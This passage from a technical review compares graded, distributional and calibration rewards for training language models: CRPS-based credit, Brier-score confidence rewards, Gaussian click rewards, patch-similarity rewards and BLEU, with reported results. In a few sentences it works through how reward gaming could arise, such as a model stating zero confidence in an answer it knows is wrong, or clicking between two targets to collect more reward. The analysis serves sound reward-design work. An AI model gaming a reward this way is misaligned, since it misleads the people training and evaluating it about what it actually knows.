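The second average covers all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. A lower score is better, so the reward is the negative of the CRPS. The first term penalises answers for being far from the truth, and the second offsets part of that penalty when the answers are spread out. In the running example, always answering 10 has an expected CRPS of 4.3. Answering 0, 10 and 11 with their true probabilities lowers it to 2.6. This matching policy did badly under exact match and squared error, but it is the best policy under the CRPS.

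The CRPS is a single score for the whole group, but the training algorithm needs a reward for each rollout. DAR therefore removes one answer at a time and measures how much worse the group's score becomes. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a target of 5 and the answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the full group is 2 − 1.111 = 0.889. Without 3 it would be 1, and without either 4 or 8 it would be 1.25.

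| Answer (target 5) | Squared-error reward | GRPO advantage | DAR credit | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.20 | 0.111 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.11 | 0.361 | 0.71 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.31 | 0.361 | 0.71 |

The answer 8 is three times as far from the target as 4 but gets the same credit, because it is the only answer above the target. Squared error would make 8 less likely, while DAR makes 3 less likely, since 4 is closer to the target on the same side.

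Each training question has only one recorded answer, so DAR does not reward variety on questions the model can answer with certainty. If the prompt determines the answer, the best possible CRPS is zero, which the model reaches by always giving the right number. In a finite group, the formula also slightly understates the spread (with 12 rollouts, it gives 11/12 of the true value), so it favours forecasts that are a little too narrow.

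Park and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-4B to predict the running time of GPU kernels, the peak memory use of Python programs and three properties of molecules. They used GRPO with 12 rollouts per prompt and averaged 32 samples for each final prediction.

| Task | Measure | Supervised training | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel running time | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
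| Peak memory | Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

The squared-error reward did about as well as supervised training on both code tasks, although Chen and colleagues report that this kind of reward beat supervised training in their regression experiments. Of the training methods compared, DAR did best on all five tasks, but its gain on solubility was tiny. Uni-Mol, a specialized model that uses molecules' three-dimensional structure, was still more accurate than DAR on all three molecular tasks.

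As predicted, the squared-error reward nearly eliminated the spread of the model's samples. On the memory task, the standard deviation of the samples for a given program was about 2,070 bytes after supervised training, 303 bytes after DAR and 0.002 bytes after squared-error training. The squared-error model gave almost the same number every time, even though its predictions missed by almost 30,000 bytes on average. Park and colleagues also rescaled each model's spread after training and checked how often its 90% prediction intervals contained the truth. Averaged over the five datasets, the coverage was off by 0.42 with squared error, 0.15 with supervised training and 0.03 with DAR. Supervised training had a better CRPS than DAR on kernel running time (0.307 compared with 0.339), where DAR's predictions were too concentrated for a few difficult programs.

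Keeping some spread can also improve the averaged prediction, because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. On kernel running time, the share of groups with answers on both sides of the truth rose from 37.7% with squared error to 53.6% with DAR. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward achieved most of DAR's gain on hydration energy (an error of 2.388) but did not help on kernel running time (a correlation of 0.59). DAR also needs enough rollouts to form a useful forecast, and with four per prompt, its correlation on kernel running time was only 0.59.

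### Rewarding honest confidence

DAR needs answers that have a distance between them. For a factual question, a model can express uncertainty by stating the probability that its answer is right. Exact match gives it no incentive to state this probability honestly, because the stated probability doesn't affect the reward. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance.

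Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In the running example, answering 0 with a confidence of 1 earns −0.2 on average, while answering 0 with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. When the model's stated confidence matches its probability *p* of being right, it earns *p*² on average, so answering 10 with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. Like exact match, RLCR favours the most probable answer and rewards guessing over saying nothing, but the model now has to report low confidence in a guess to earn the most reward. RLCR also ignores how close a wrong answer is, so an answer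 of 10 counts as simply wrong when the truth is 11.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the same problem arises if the correctness term is kept but a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, stated with 40% confidence, would then earn 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

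*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives another way to understand the RLCR reward. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least *t*. An accepted answer earns 1 − *t* if it is right and loses *t* if it is wrong, and a rejected answer earns nothing. The RLCR reward is twice the average of this score over all values of *t* from 0 to 1. Exact match is the case *t* = 0, where the user accepts every answer and a wrong answer scores 0.

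Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table also gives averages for six datasets that the model had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
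|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Exact match | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Exact match, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with exact match was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get if its confidence were close to 100% on every answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, exact-match training made calibration worse.

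Part of the gap may come from practice at stating confidence, which the exact-match model had to do only during evaluation. But asking that model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while RLCR achieved 0.09 without that step. The separate classifier came close to RLCR without any change to the reward. On maths problems, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its main disadvantage is the need to train and run a second large model.

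### When the model never states low confidence

Like exact match on hard questions, RLCR can only reinforce responses that the model samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

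*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more complete failure. During 437 steps of training with an RLCR-style reward, Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so better settings might have worked.

Wang and colleagues address the problem with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for its correct responses and 0.2 for its wrong ones. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses at each confidence level, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct responses.

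On eight maths benchmarks, the average calibration error of Qwen3-8B was 0.32 after exact-match training, 0.14 after RLCR and 0.09 after RLCR with the supervised stage. On eight general reasoning benchmarks, the figures were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.18. Accuracy was slightly higher with the supervised stage on both sets of benchmarks. Adding the stage also reduced calibration error with four other confidence rewards, which suggests that the narrow range of starting confidences was a large part of the problem. *RL-ARC* (2026) changes the reward instead, adding the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

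### Several answers in one response

With RLCR, the model states how likely its chosen answer is to be right, but not what the alternatives are. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average Brier penalty. In the running example, the ideal response would list 0, 10 and 11 with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the model would still express its uncertainty even if every rollout were identical.

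Puri and colleagues compared training a model to list several answers with drawing several samples from a model trained to give one. On short programming tasks, without confidence scores, listing answers raised the accuracy of the first answer from 29% to 49% and used fewer than half as many tokens per set of answers. On medical diagnosis, where several conditions could fit the same symptoms, it raised the score for correct diagnoses in a set of three from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. The part of the reward that counts correct answers is the same wherever they appear in the list, so it gives the model no incentive to put the most likely one first.

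## Graded rewards for numbers, ratings and screen positions

For a running time, a quality rating or a click on a screen, a closer answer is usually a better one, so a graded reward has a good chance of helping. The designer still has to choose how to measure distance and how quickly the reward should fall as distance grows. These are common choices:

| Task | Reward | How it falls |
|---|---|---|
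| Predicting a quantity | −(prediction − truth)² | No lower limit |
| Reading a value from a chart | (1 − e/0.02)², where e is the relative error | 0 from an error of 2% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 1 if exact, 0.5 if one grade off | 0 from two grades off |
| Drawing a box | Intersection over union: shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together | 0 once the boxes stop overlapping |
| Clicking on a target | exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre | Approaches 0 at a rate set by σ |

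### Numbers written digit by digit

GenRe² (Generative Reinforced Regressor) is Chen and colleagues' method of scoring complete numbers by squared error. Their main experiments used small networks, not large language models. For each of 100 tabular datasets, they trained a network with cross-entropy to read a row and write the target as eight binary digits. They then continued training from that checkpoint with several methods. Three of them (two versions of NTL, and DIST²) added a penalty for each wrong token based on its distance from the right one. The others used the negative squared error as a reward, with 16 rollouts per row, under either GRPO or ReMax. ReMax takes each rollout's reward and subtracts the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

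The table shows root-mean-square error (RMSE, lower is better) and R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. Each prediction combines 128 samples.

| Further training | RMSE, median of samples | RMSE, mean of samples | R², mean of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.548 | 0.533 | 0.637 |
| NTL-WAS | 0.548 | 0.531 | 0.639 |
| NTL-MSE | 0.548 | 0.532 | 0.634 |
| DIST² | 0.546 | 0.581 | 0.468 |
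| Squared-error reward, GRPO | 0.532 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Squared-error reward, ReMax | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.651 |

ReMax cut the error by about 5% when the prediction was the median of the samples and 3% when it was the mean. The token penalties made little difference, except that DIST² did much worse with the mean. GRPO's results were mixed, and its R² with the mean was slightly below the starting model's.

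GRPO did much worse when the network wrote decimal digits, falling below the starting model. Chen and colleagues changed one component at a time to find out why. GRPO's error was 0.563, compared with 0.546 for ReMax. Removing the division by the standard deviation lowered GRPO's error to 0.548, while changing the baseline or removing the limit on update size had almost no effect. They suspect that the division biases the gradient. It gives a row of nearly right answers as much weight as a row of answers that are far off, although the second row contributes much more to the squared error.

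In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started from a pretrained model that predicts how programs will perform from their source code. Memory use and running time vary so widely that a few extreme values would dominate a squared error. The researchers therefore mapped the values onto a bell curve by rank before computing the reward, and capped the penalty at 50.

| Further training | Rank correlation, peak memory | R², peak memory | Rank correlation, GPU kernel time | R², GPU kernel time |
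|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | 0.009 | 0.536 | −0.003 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.913 | −0.002 | 0.555 | −224.8 |
| Squared-error reward, ReMax | 0.967 | 0.083 | 0.598 | −0.001 |

The reward improved the ranking of programs on both tasks. The R² values near zero mean the predictions were hardly better than always guessing the average, in squared error on the reported scale. This makes sense because the reward preserves the order of the programs but compresses the largest differences between them. Each row comes from a single trained model.

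GenRe² is good evidence that scoring the whole number can work better than penalizing separate tokens. It is weaker evidence about how graded rewards compare with exact-match rewards, because Chen and colleagues did not train a model with an exact-match reward. Some of the gain could come from training on the model's own samples.

The training also made the models' answers more alike, as expected with a squared-error reward. On a bike-rental dataset, the entropy of the output distribution (a measure of its spread) fell by more than half. Individual samples became more accurate on most of the 100 datasets. But when Chen and colleagues drew *k* samples and kept the one closest to the truth, the trained model did better only for small *k*, and the starting model overtook it as *k* grew. On pass@k, starting models can similarly overtake models trained with exact-match rewards.

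### Reading values from charts

If a chart doesn't print its values, readers can only estimate them. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count an answer as correct if it is within 2% of the true value. They say human estimates consistently fall within this margin, although people scored only 78.6% on their benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model called ChartReasoner with the quadratic reward in the first table. If the true value is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns 0.81, 101 earns 0.25 and 101.8 earns 0.01. An answer of 101 therefore earns only a quarter of the full reward in training, although it would pass the benchmark. The reward falls fastest for small errors and levels off towards the limit, which is the reverse of how Zhang and colleagues describe it. The curve 1 − (e/0.02)² would match their description and give 101 a reward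 of 0.75.

Relative error is also poorly suited to charts. A 2% tolerance allows an error of 20 for a bar of height 1,000 but only 0.2 for a bar of height 10, even though both bars may be on the same axis and equally hard to read to the nearest pixel. Relative error is also undefined when the true value is zero. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems on their synthetic charts by dividing the error by the range of the axis.

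Reinforcement learning with the quadratic reward raised accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark from 45.9% to 56.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 58.3% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion. Adding a supervised stage beforehand raised the scores to 60.1% and 66.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a pass/fail reward, so it is unclear whether the partial credit helped. They selected training questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so a pass/fail reward with the same 2% margin would often have produced a training signal too.

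### Half credit for a rating one grade off

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) directly tested partial credit while training Qwen3-4B to judge how closely chatbot responses match what a native speaker would write, across 47 language varieties. The model grades two responses to the same prompt, each from 1 to 5, and the reward is based on how its grades compare with human grades.

The basic reward is 1 for each correct grade. One addition gives 0.5 for a grade that is one off. Another gives a bonus of 1 if the two grades rank the responses as the human grades do, including ties. All four versions also have small penalties for badly formatted output.

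| Reward | Macro-F1 for grades | Correct order or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 37.1 | 58.3% |
| Exact match and half credit | 37.3 | 51.5% |
| Exact match and order bonus | 37.1 | 60.5% |
| Exact match, half credit and order bonus | 39.4 | 60.0% |

Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. Half credit alone barely changed macro-F1 and made the model considerably worse at identifying the better response. With the order bonus, half credit improved the grades and barely worsened the ordering.

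One possible explanation is that half credit encourages middle grades when the model is uncertain. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.4 to a response deserving a 3, 0.2 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 5. Under exact match, 3 and 5 each earn 0.4 on average and 4 earns 0.2. With half credit for a grade that is off by one, 3 and 5 each earn 0.5 and 4 earns 0.6, so the least likely grade becomes the best choice. A model that chooses middle grades for both responses will often give them the same grade, and so miss the order bonus when one response is better. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test this explanation.

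### Clicking on the right part of a screen

A model that operates a computer has to convert an instruction such as "open the settings" into a position on a screenshot. The usual reward is 1 if the position is inside the target's box and 0 otherwise, so a click one pixel outside a button gets the same reward as a click on the far side of the screen.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced this with two graded rewards and added them together. Their model predicts a box, and the centre of the box serves as the click. The point reward is

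exp(−½ × [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the centres of the predicted box and the target. In the main experiments, σx is half the target's width and σy is half its height. For a button 100 pixels wide, a horizontal error of 50 pixels earns 0.61, an error of 100 earns 0.14 and an error of 200 earns 0.0003.

The coverage reward represents each box as a Gaussian distribution and measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 only when the boxes have the same position and size. If only the position differs, the reward follows the same curve as the point reward but twice as wide, so the same three errors give rewards of 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14. Intersection over union gives 0 to any box that doesn't overlap the target, however near it is.

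Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on about 100,000 examples using GRPO with eight rollouts per instruction. They measured accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail: predicted centre inside the target | 87.4% |
| Pass/fail: intersection over union above 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Sum of the two pass/fail rewards | 86.5% |
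| Gaussian rewards inside the target, 0 outside | 88.4% |
| Gaussian rewards everywhere, same σ for every target | 87.8% |
| Gaussian rewards everywhere, σ scaled to the target | 93.3% |

The best graded reward beat the best pass/fail reward by 5.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when positions outside the target earned nothing, so most of the advantage came from credit for near misses.

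The pass/fail runs were weak, though. Tang and colleagues report that the untrained model scored 88.8%, so training on 100,000 examples with a pass/fail reward seems to have made it slightly worse. A better-tuned pass/fail run might close some of the gap.

On ten difficult examples that the model had initially got wrong, the average distance between prediction and target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels with the Gaussian rewards, but fluctuated between 200 and 400 pixels with the pass/fail rewards. These examples illustrate the difference, but they were hand-picked and are too few to measure it.

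Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, give no credit for misses. Their reward is 0 outside the target and

1 + exp(−C × d²)

inside it, where *d* rises from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edges and the constant *C* controls how sharply the reward falls. For a model with 3 billion parameters, grading the hits improved performance by 10% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software with much lower scores. It helped only slightly on ScreenSpot-v2.

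This reward still gives no signal when every rollout misses. When that happens, Lian and colleagues crop the screenshot to a smaller region that contains the target and let the model try again, for up to four attempts in total. Cropping improved performance on ScreenSpot-Pro by 12.4%. Without it, between 19% and 38% of the training examples would have given no signal in the first pass through the data.

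Lian and colleagues' formula also guarantees that every hit earns more than every miss, but Tang and colleagues' formula does not. For example, if a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high and the predicted box has the right size, a prediction centred on the button's corner earns about 1.15 out of 2. A prediction centred 5 pixels beyond the middle of the button's right edge earns about 1.41, even though it would miss the button.

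### Partial credit for using a tool

Dong and colleagues apply graded rewards to an intermediate step. They train a model to zoom, rotate and draw on an image, first with rewards for using these tools correctly and then with rewards for the final answer. When the model draws a line or marks a point at a distance *d* from the right place, it earns

max(0, 1 − d/T)

For a point, *T* is a quarter of the image's diagonal. If the task needs several marks, the program pairs the model's marks with the correct ones, doubles the sum of the pairs' scores, and divides by the total number of marks in both sets. For example, if the model draws two of three required points and they score 0.9 and 0.8, the reward is 2 × 1.7 / 5 = 0.68.

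Dong and colleagues compared this reward with a pass/fail version that required the mark to be within 10 pixels of the correct position. Under the pass/fail reward, the model used the point-marking tool an average of 0.23 times per sample, because it almost never discovered how to use the tool well. Under the graded reward, it used the tool 0.643 times per sample. But accuracy on ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts, rose only from 37.9% to 39.1%.

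The comparison also changed both the type of reward and the distance within which it gives credit. On a square image 768 pixels wide, the graded reward gives some credit up to 272 pixels from the target, whereas the pass/fail reward stops at 10. A pass/fail reward with a wider limit might also have led the model to draw.

Their reward for zooming shows that the measure of closeness should depend on what the answer is for. Suppose the relevant part of an image is a square 100 pixels wide. A crop 200 pixels wide that contains the whole square has an intersection over union of 0.25, and so does a crop 50 pixels wide that shows only a quarter of it. The large crop is much more useful, since the model can still see everything it needs. Dong and colleagues therefore use the score

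2TP / (2TP + 0.1 × FP + FN)

where TP is the number of relevant pixels in the crop, FP is the number of irrelevant pixels in the crop, and FN is the number of relevant pixels left out. The large crop scores 0.87 and the small one 0.40. Compared with giving both kinds of error full weight, this raised accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of finding small details, from 42.9% to 46.3%. Their settings also list a cut-off of 0.5, and their illustration gives a generous crop the full reward, so the training code may have turned this score into pass or fail.

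### A few tiers instead of a continuous score

A reward can also have too many levels. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, propose a method called Sweet Spot Learning, which groups answers into a few tiers. The reward is

C + α × S

where *C* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *S* is the value of the answer's tier, and α sets how much the tiers count. For a click, the program computes a Gaussian score around the target's centre and rounds it down to the nearest threshold. With thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, for instance, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 would both become 0.9.

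Wu and colleagues report that tiered rewards outperformed both pass/fail and continuous rewards on tasks that included planning and puzzles. Their method matched or beat GRPO trained with a pass/fail reward while using 40% as many training samples.

One argument for tiered rewards is that small differences in a continuous score are often noise, which GRPO magnifies. If all the clicks in a group land within a pixel or two of the centre, a continuous reward still ranks them, whereas a tiered reward would normally score them the same and cause no update. The drawback of tiers is that two almost identical clicks on either side of a threshold get different rewards, and GRPO then magnifies that difference.

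Wu and colleagues also prove that their tiered reward gives a cleaner gradient than a pass/fail reward if higher tier scores tend to go with updates that improve success. The theorem doesn't compare tiers with continuous scores, so only the experiments support choosing tiers over them.

These results are consistent with the evidence that credit for near misses helps. In the screen tasks, the tiers only rank successful clicks, and a click outside the target scores 0 for both *C* and *S*. In the puzzles, failed attempts can earn some reward. The program divides a maze or Sudoku grid into nine blocks and compares each with the solution. A block gets 1 if seven to nine cells match, 2/3 if four to six match, and 1/3 if three or fewer match. A Sudoku with two wrong digits in every block would therefore get the same *S* as a perfect one, and only *C* would differ.

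### How wide the reward curve should be

The width σ of a Gaussian reward determines which errors it can distinguish in practice, even though the reward has no fixed cut-off. Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and four clicks land at horizontal distances of 0, 40, 60 and 200 pixels from its centre. The first two are hits. The table gives the point reward for three values of σ, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

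| Distance from centre | σ = 5 | σ = 50 | σ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hit) | 1.00 (1.73) | 1.00 (1.22) | 1.000 (0.68) |
| 40 (hit) | 0.00 (−0.58) | 0.73 (0.47) | 0.997 (0.58) |
| 60 (miss) | 0.00 (−0.58) | 0.49 (−0.18) | 0.993 (0.46) |
| 200 (miss) | 0.00 (−0.58) | 0.00 (−1.51) | 0.923 (−1.73) |

The narrow curve is even stricter than a pass/fail reward, because it gives almost nothing to a click that hits the button 40 pixels from its centre. If the first click were not in the group, the other three would all have rewards close to zero. Those rewards would still differ slightly, but implementations of GRPO usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes differences this small negligible.

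The wide curve gives the near miss almost the same reward as a perfect click. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation restores the overall size of the update but leaves the relative gaps between rewards unchanged. The three closest clicks all become more likely, including the miss, and the update mostly pushes the model away from the farthest one. When σ is much larger than every error, the reward is approximately 1 − d²/2σ², so under GRPO a very wide Gaussian acts like a squared-error reward.

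A wide curve can also favour clicking between two possible targets, even though that is always wrong. Suppose two identical buttons, each 100 pixels wide, have centres 150 pixels apart, and the model has a 50% chance of picking the right one. With σ = 50, clicking the centre of either button earns 0.51 on average, and clicking halfway between them earns 0.32. With σ = 200, either button earns 0.88 and the halfway point earns 0.93, so the model gets the highest average reward by clicking in the gap and missing both buttons.

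Tang and colleagues tried several widths, and accuracy varied less than these examples might suggest. It was 92.9% with σ at twice the target's size and 92.2% at three times. They also report 91.4% with σ at half the target's size, but their main result used the same setting and reached 93.3%. If both descriptions are correct, two runs with the same reward differed by 1.9 points, so the differences between these widths may be due to chance. Using a single width for every target lowered accuracy the most, to 87.8%. A fixed width that suits a large panel is too lenient for a small icon, and one that suits the icon is too strict for the panel.

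## Graded rewards for text and code

Unlike numbers and screen positions, text and programs have no obvious measure of distance from a correct answer. Changing one character can break a program, and two programs with hardly a line in common can do the same job. Designers therefore use substitutes for distance, such as the similarity between the model's output and a reference text or, for code only, the share of unit tests passed. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks the result. Both substitutes give a score from 0 to 1, where 1 usually means that the answer works, but scores in between are much harder to interpret.

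### How the scores work

Sequence matching compares two strings character by character. SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library, finds the longest block of characters that the strings share, then looks for more shared blocks on either side of it. The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in the shared blocks and T is the total number of characters in both strings.

Suppose a program crashes because it divides by a count of zero, and the developer fixed it by adding `if count == 0: return 0`. Three possible fixes from a model would score as follows:

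| Model's fix | Does it work? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if count == 0: return 0` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `if not count: return 0` | Yes | 0.80 |
| `if count == 1: return 0` | No | 0.96 |

The broken fix scores higher than the working alternative because it differs from the reference by only one character.

Word-overlap F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. It ignores word order. If the reference is "New York City", the answer "New York" scores 0.8 and "Mexico City" scores 0.4.

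BLEU, a measure that researchers developed for machine translation, does take word order into account:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP, the brevity penalty, stops a model from scoring well by writing only a few safe words. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the output.

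If the reference is "the new drug is safe for children under five", inserting "not" before "safe" reverses the meaning, but the sentence still gets a BLEU score of 0.66. The paraphrase "children under five can take the new drug safely" scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Implementations often smooth the counts to avoid such zeros. Adding one to each count raises the paraphrase to 0.38 but also raises the negated sentence to 0.70.

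The pass rate needs no reference text. A program that passes 84 of 100 tests scores 0.84, however it is written. But the score doesn't show whether passing the other 16 tests would take a small correction or a completely different program.

### Rewarding patches that resemble the developer's

Running tests on real software projects during training takes a lot of computation, and many projects lack a ready-made environment to run them in. But public repositories record how developers fixed past bugs. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used these records to train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model received a bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, then wrote a patch, a set of edits to the code. The reward was −1 for a patch in the wrong format and otherwise the patch's SequenceMatcher similarity to the developer's patch, from 0 to 1. Training used GRPO for 1,600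 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 bugs per step.

The researchers tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where a patch counts if it works, even if it differs from the developer's. Given the right files and one attempt per issue, the model fixed 34.8%. The starting model fixed 5.4%, largely because only 12.2% of its edits were validly formatted. Drawing 20 samples, discarding the malformed ones and taking a majority vote raised its score to 16.6%. A supervised model trained on data built from the same bug reports, mixed with other coding and chat data, fixed 29.6%. It formatted 96.2% of its edits correctly, compared with 95.6% for the reinforcement-learning model, so formatting can't explain the gap between them.

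Wei and colleagues also trained a variant that received 1 for a patch identical to the developer's and 0 for any other patch in a valid format. It learned the format about as well as the main model, but its average reward ended training close to zero, and it repaired fewer bugs. This is as expected from the −1 penalty for an invalid format. Early in training, the model learns to format its edits because doing so avoids the penalty. Once every patch in a group has a valid format, nearly all of them get 0, and the group produces no update.

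The experiment clearly favours similarity over exact textual matching. However, an exact match is a poor test of whether a patch works, since it would reject `if not count: return 0` in the example above. Similarity has a milder version of this problem, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring patches that are written differently but work equally well. They did not train a model with a reward based on running tests, so their results do not show how much this hurts performance.

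*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on training a family of reasoning models, compares textual similarity with a reward meant to recognise equivalent patches. The developers asked another language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the two patches were equivalent, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. In both versions, an exact match earned 1, returning the original code unchanged earned 0, and a patch that the program could not parse earned −1. The developers also tried setting all similarity scores below 0.5 to 0. They started from a model with 14 billion parameters and averaged the share of issues fixed over four attempts:

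| Similarity reward | Right files supplied | Files found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Textual | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Textual, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Semantic similarity did best, but it beat plain textual similarity by only 0.4 points in one setting and 1.1 in the other. Removing low scores helped textual similarity slightly but did not help semantic similarity. The developers conclude that textual scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low semantic scores are still informative.

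Because GRPO magnifies small differences between rewards, it may reinforce a bad patch only because the patch uses the same variable names as the reference. With the cut-off, a group whose scores are all below 0.5 has no effect on training. But the evidence that low textual scores mislead training is weak, because the cut-off improved the textual reward's results by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one or two issues out of 500, and each row comes from a single training run.

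### Word overlap in answers and conversations

Exact match is much easier to achieve when the answer is a name or a number. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, compared exact match with word-overlap F1 as the reward for training Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a critic to predict the final reward. In their version, the critic predicts the reward before and after each tool call, and the change determines the credit for that step. Only the reward differed between the two models, and exact match was the main measure of accuracy for both.

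Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.2% with F1 and 48.0% with exact match, but the effect varied by benchmark. F1 raised accuracy from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several searches. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a numerical answer can be wrong despite sharing most of its words with the reference. If the reference is "42 million", F1 gives 0.5 to both "48 million" and "900 million", so it does not measure numerical closeness. This explanation fits FinQA better than GSM8K, where most answers are a single number, because F1 and exact match give the same reward when the answer and the reference are each one word. The model also trained on HotpotQA and another set of factual questions,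 which may have affected its answers to maths problems.

Some of the gain on factual questions may come from correct answers that exact match rejects. If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "President Barack Obama" scores 0 under exact match and 0.8 under F1. The evaluation accepted longer answers that contained the full name, so exact match penalized extra words during training that did not matter in the final test. The critic also makes a graded reward less useful. When every attempt at a question fails under exact match, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, but a critic can still credit a search that improved the chance of success.

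For a reply several paragraphs long, an exact match is practically impossible, so the realistic alternatives to a similarity score are supervised training and a learned reward model. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, compared all three. They trained three open models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and BLEU as the reward. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and had learned to predict human preferences. As a control, they also trained two of the models with random rewards. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks, with another language model as the judge:

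| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

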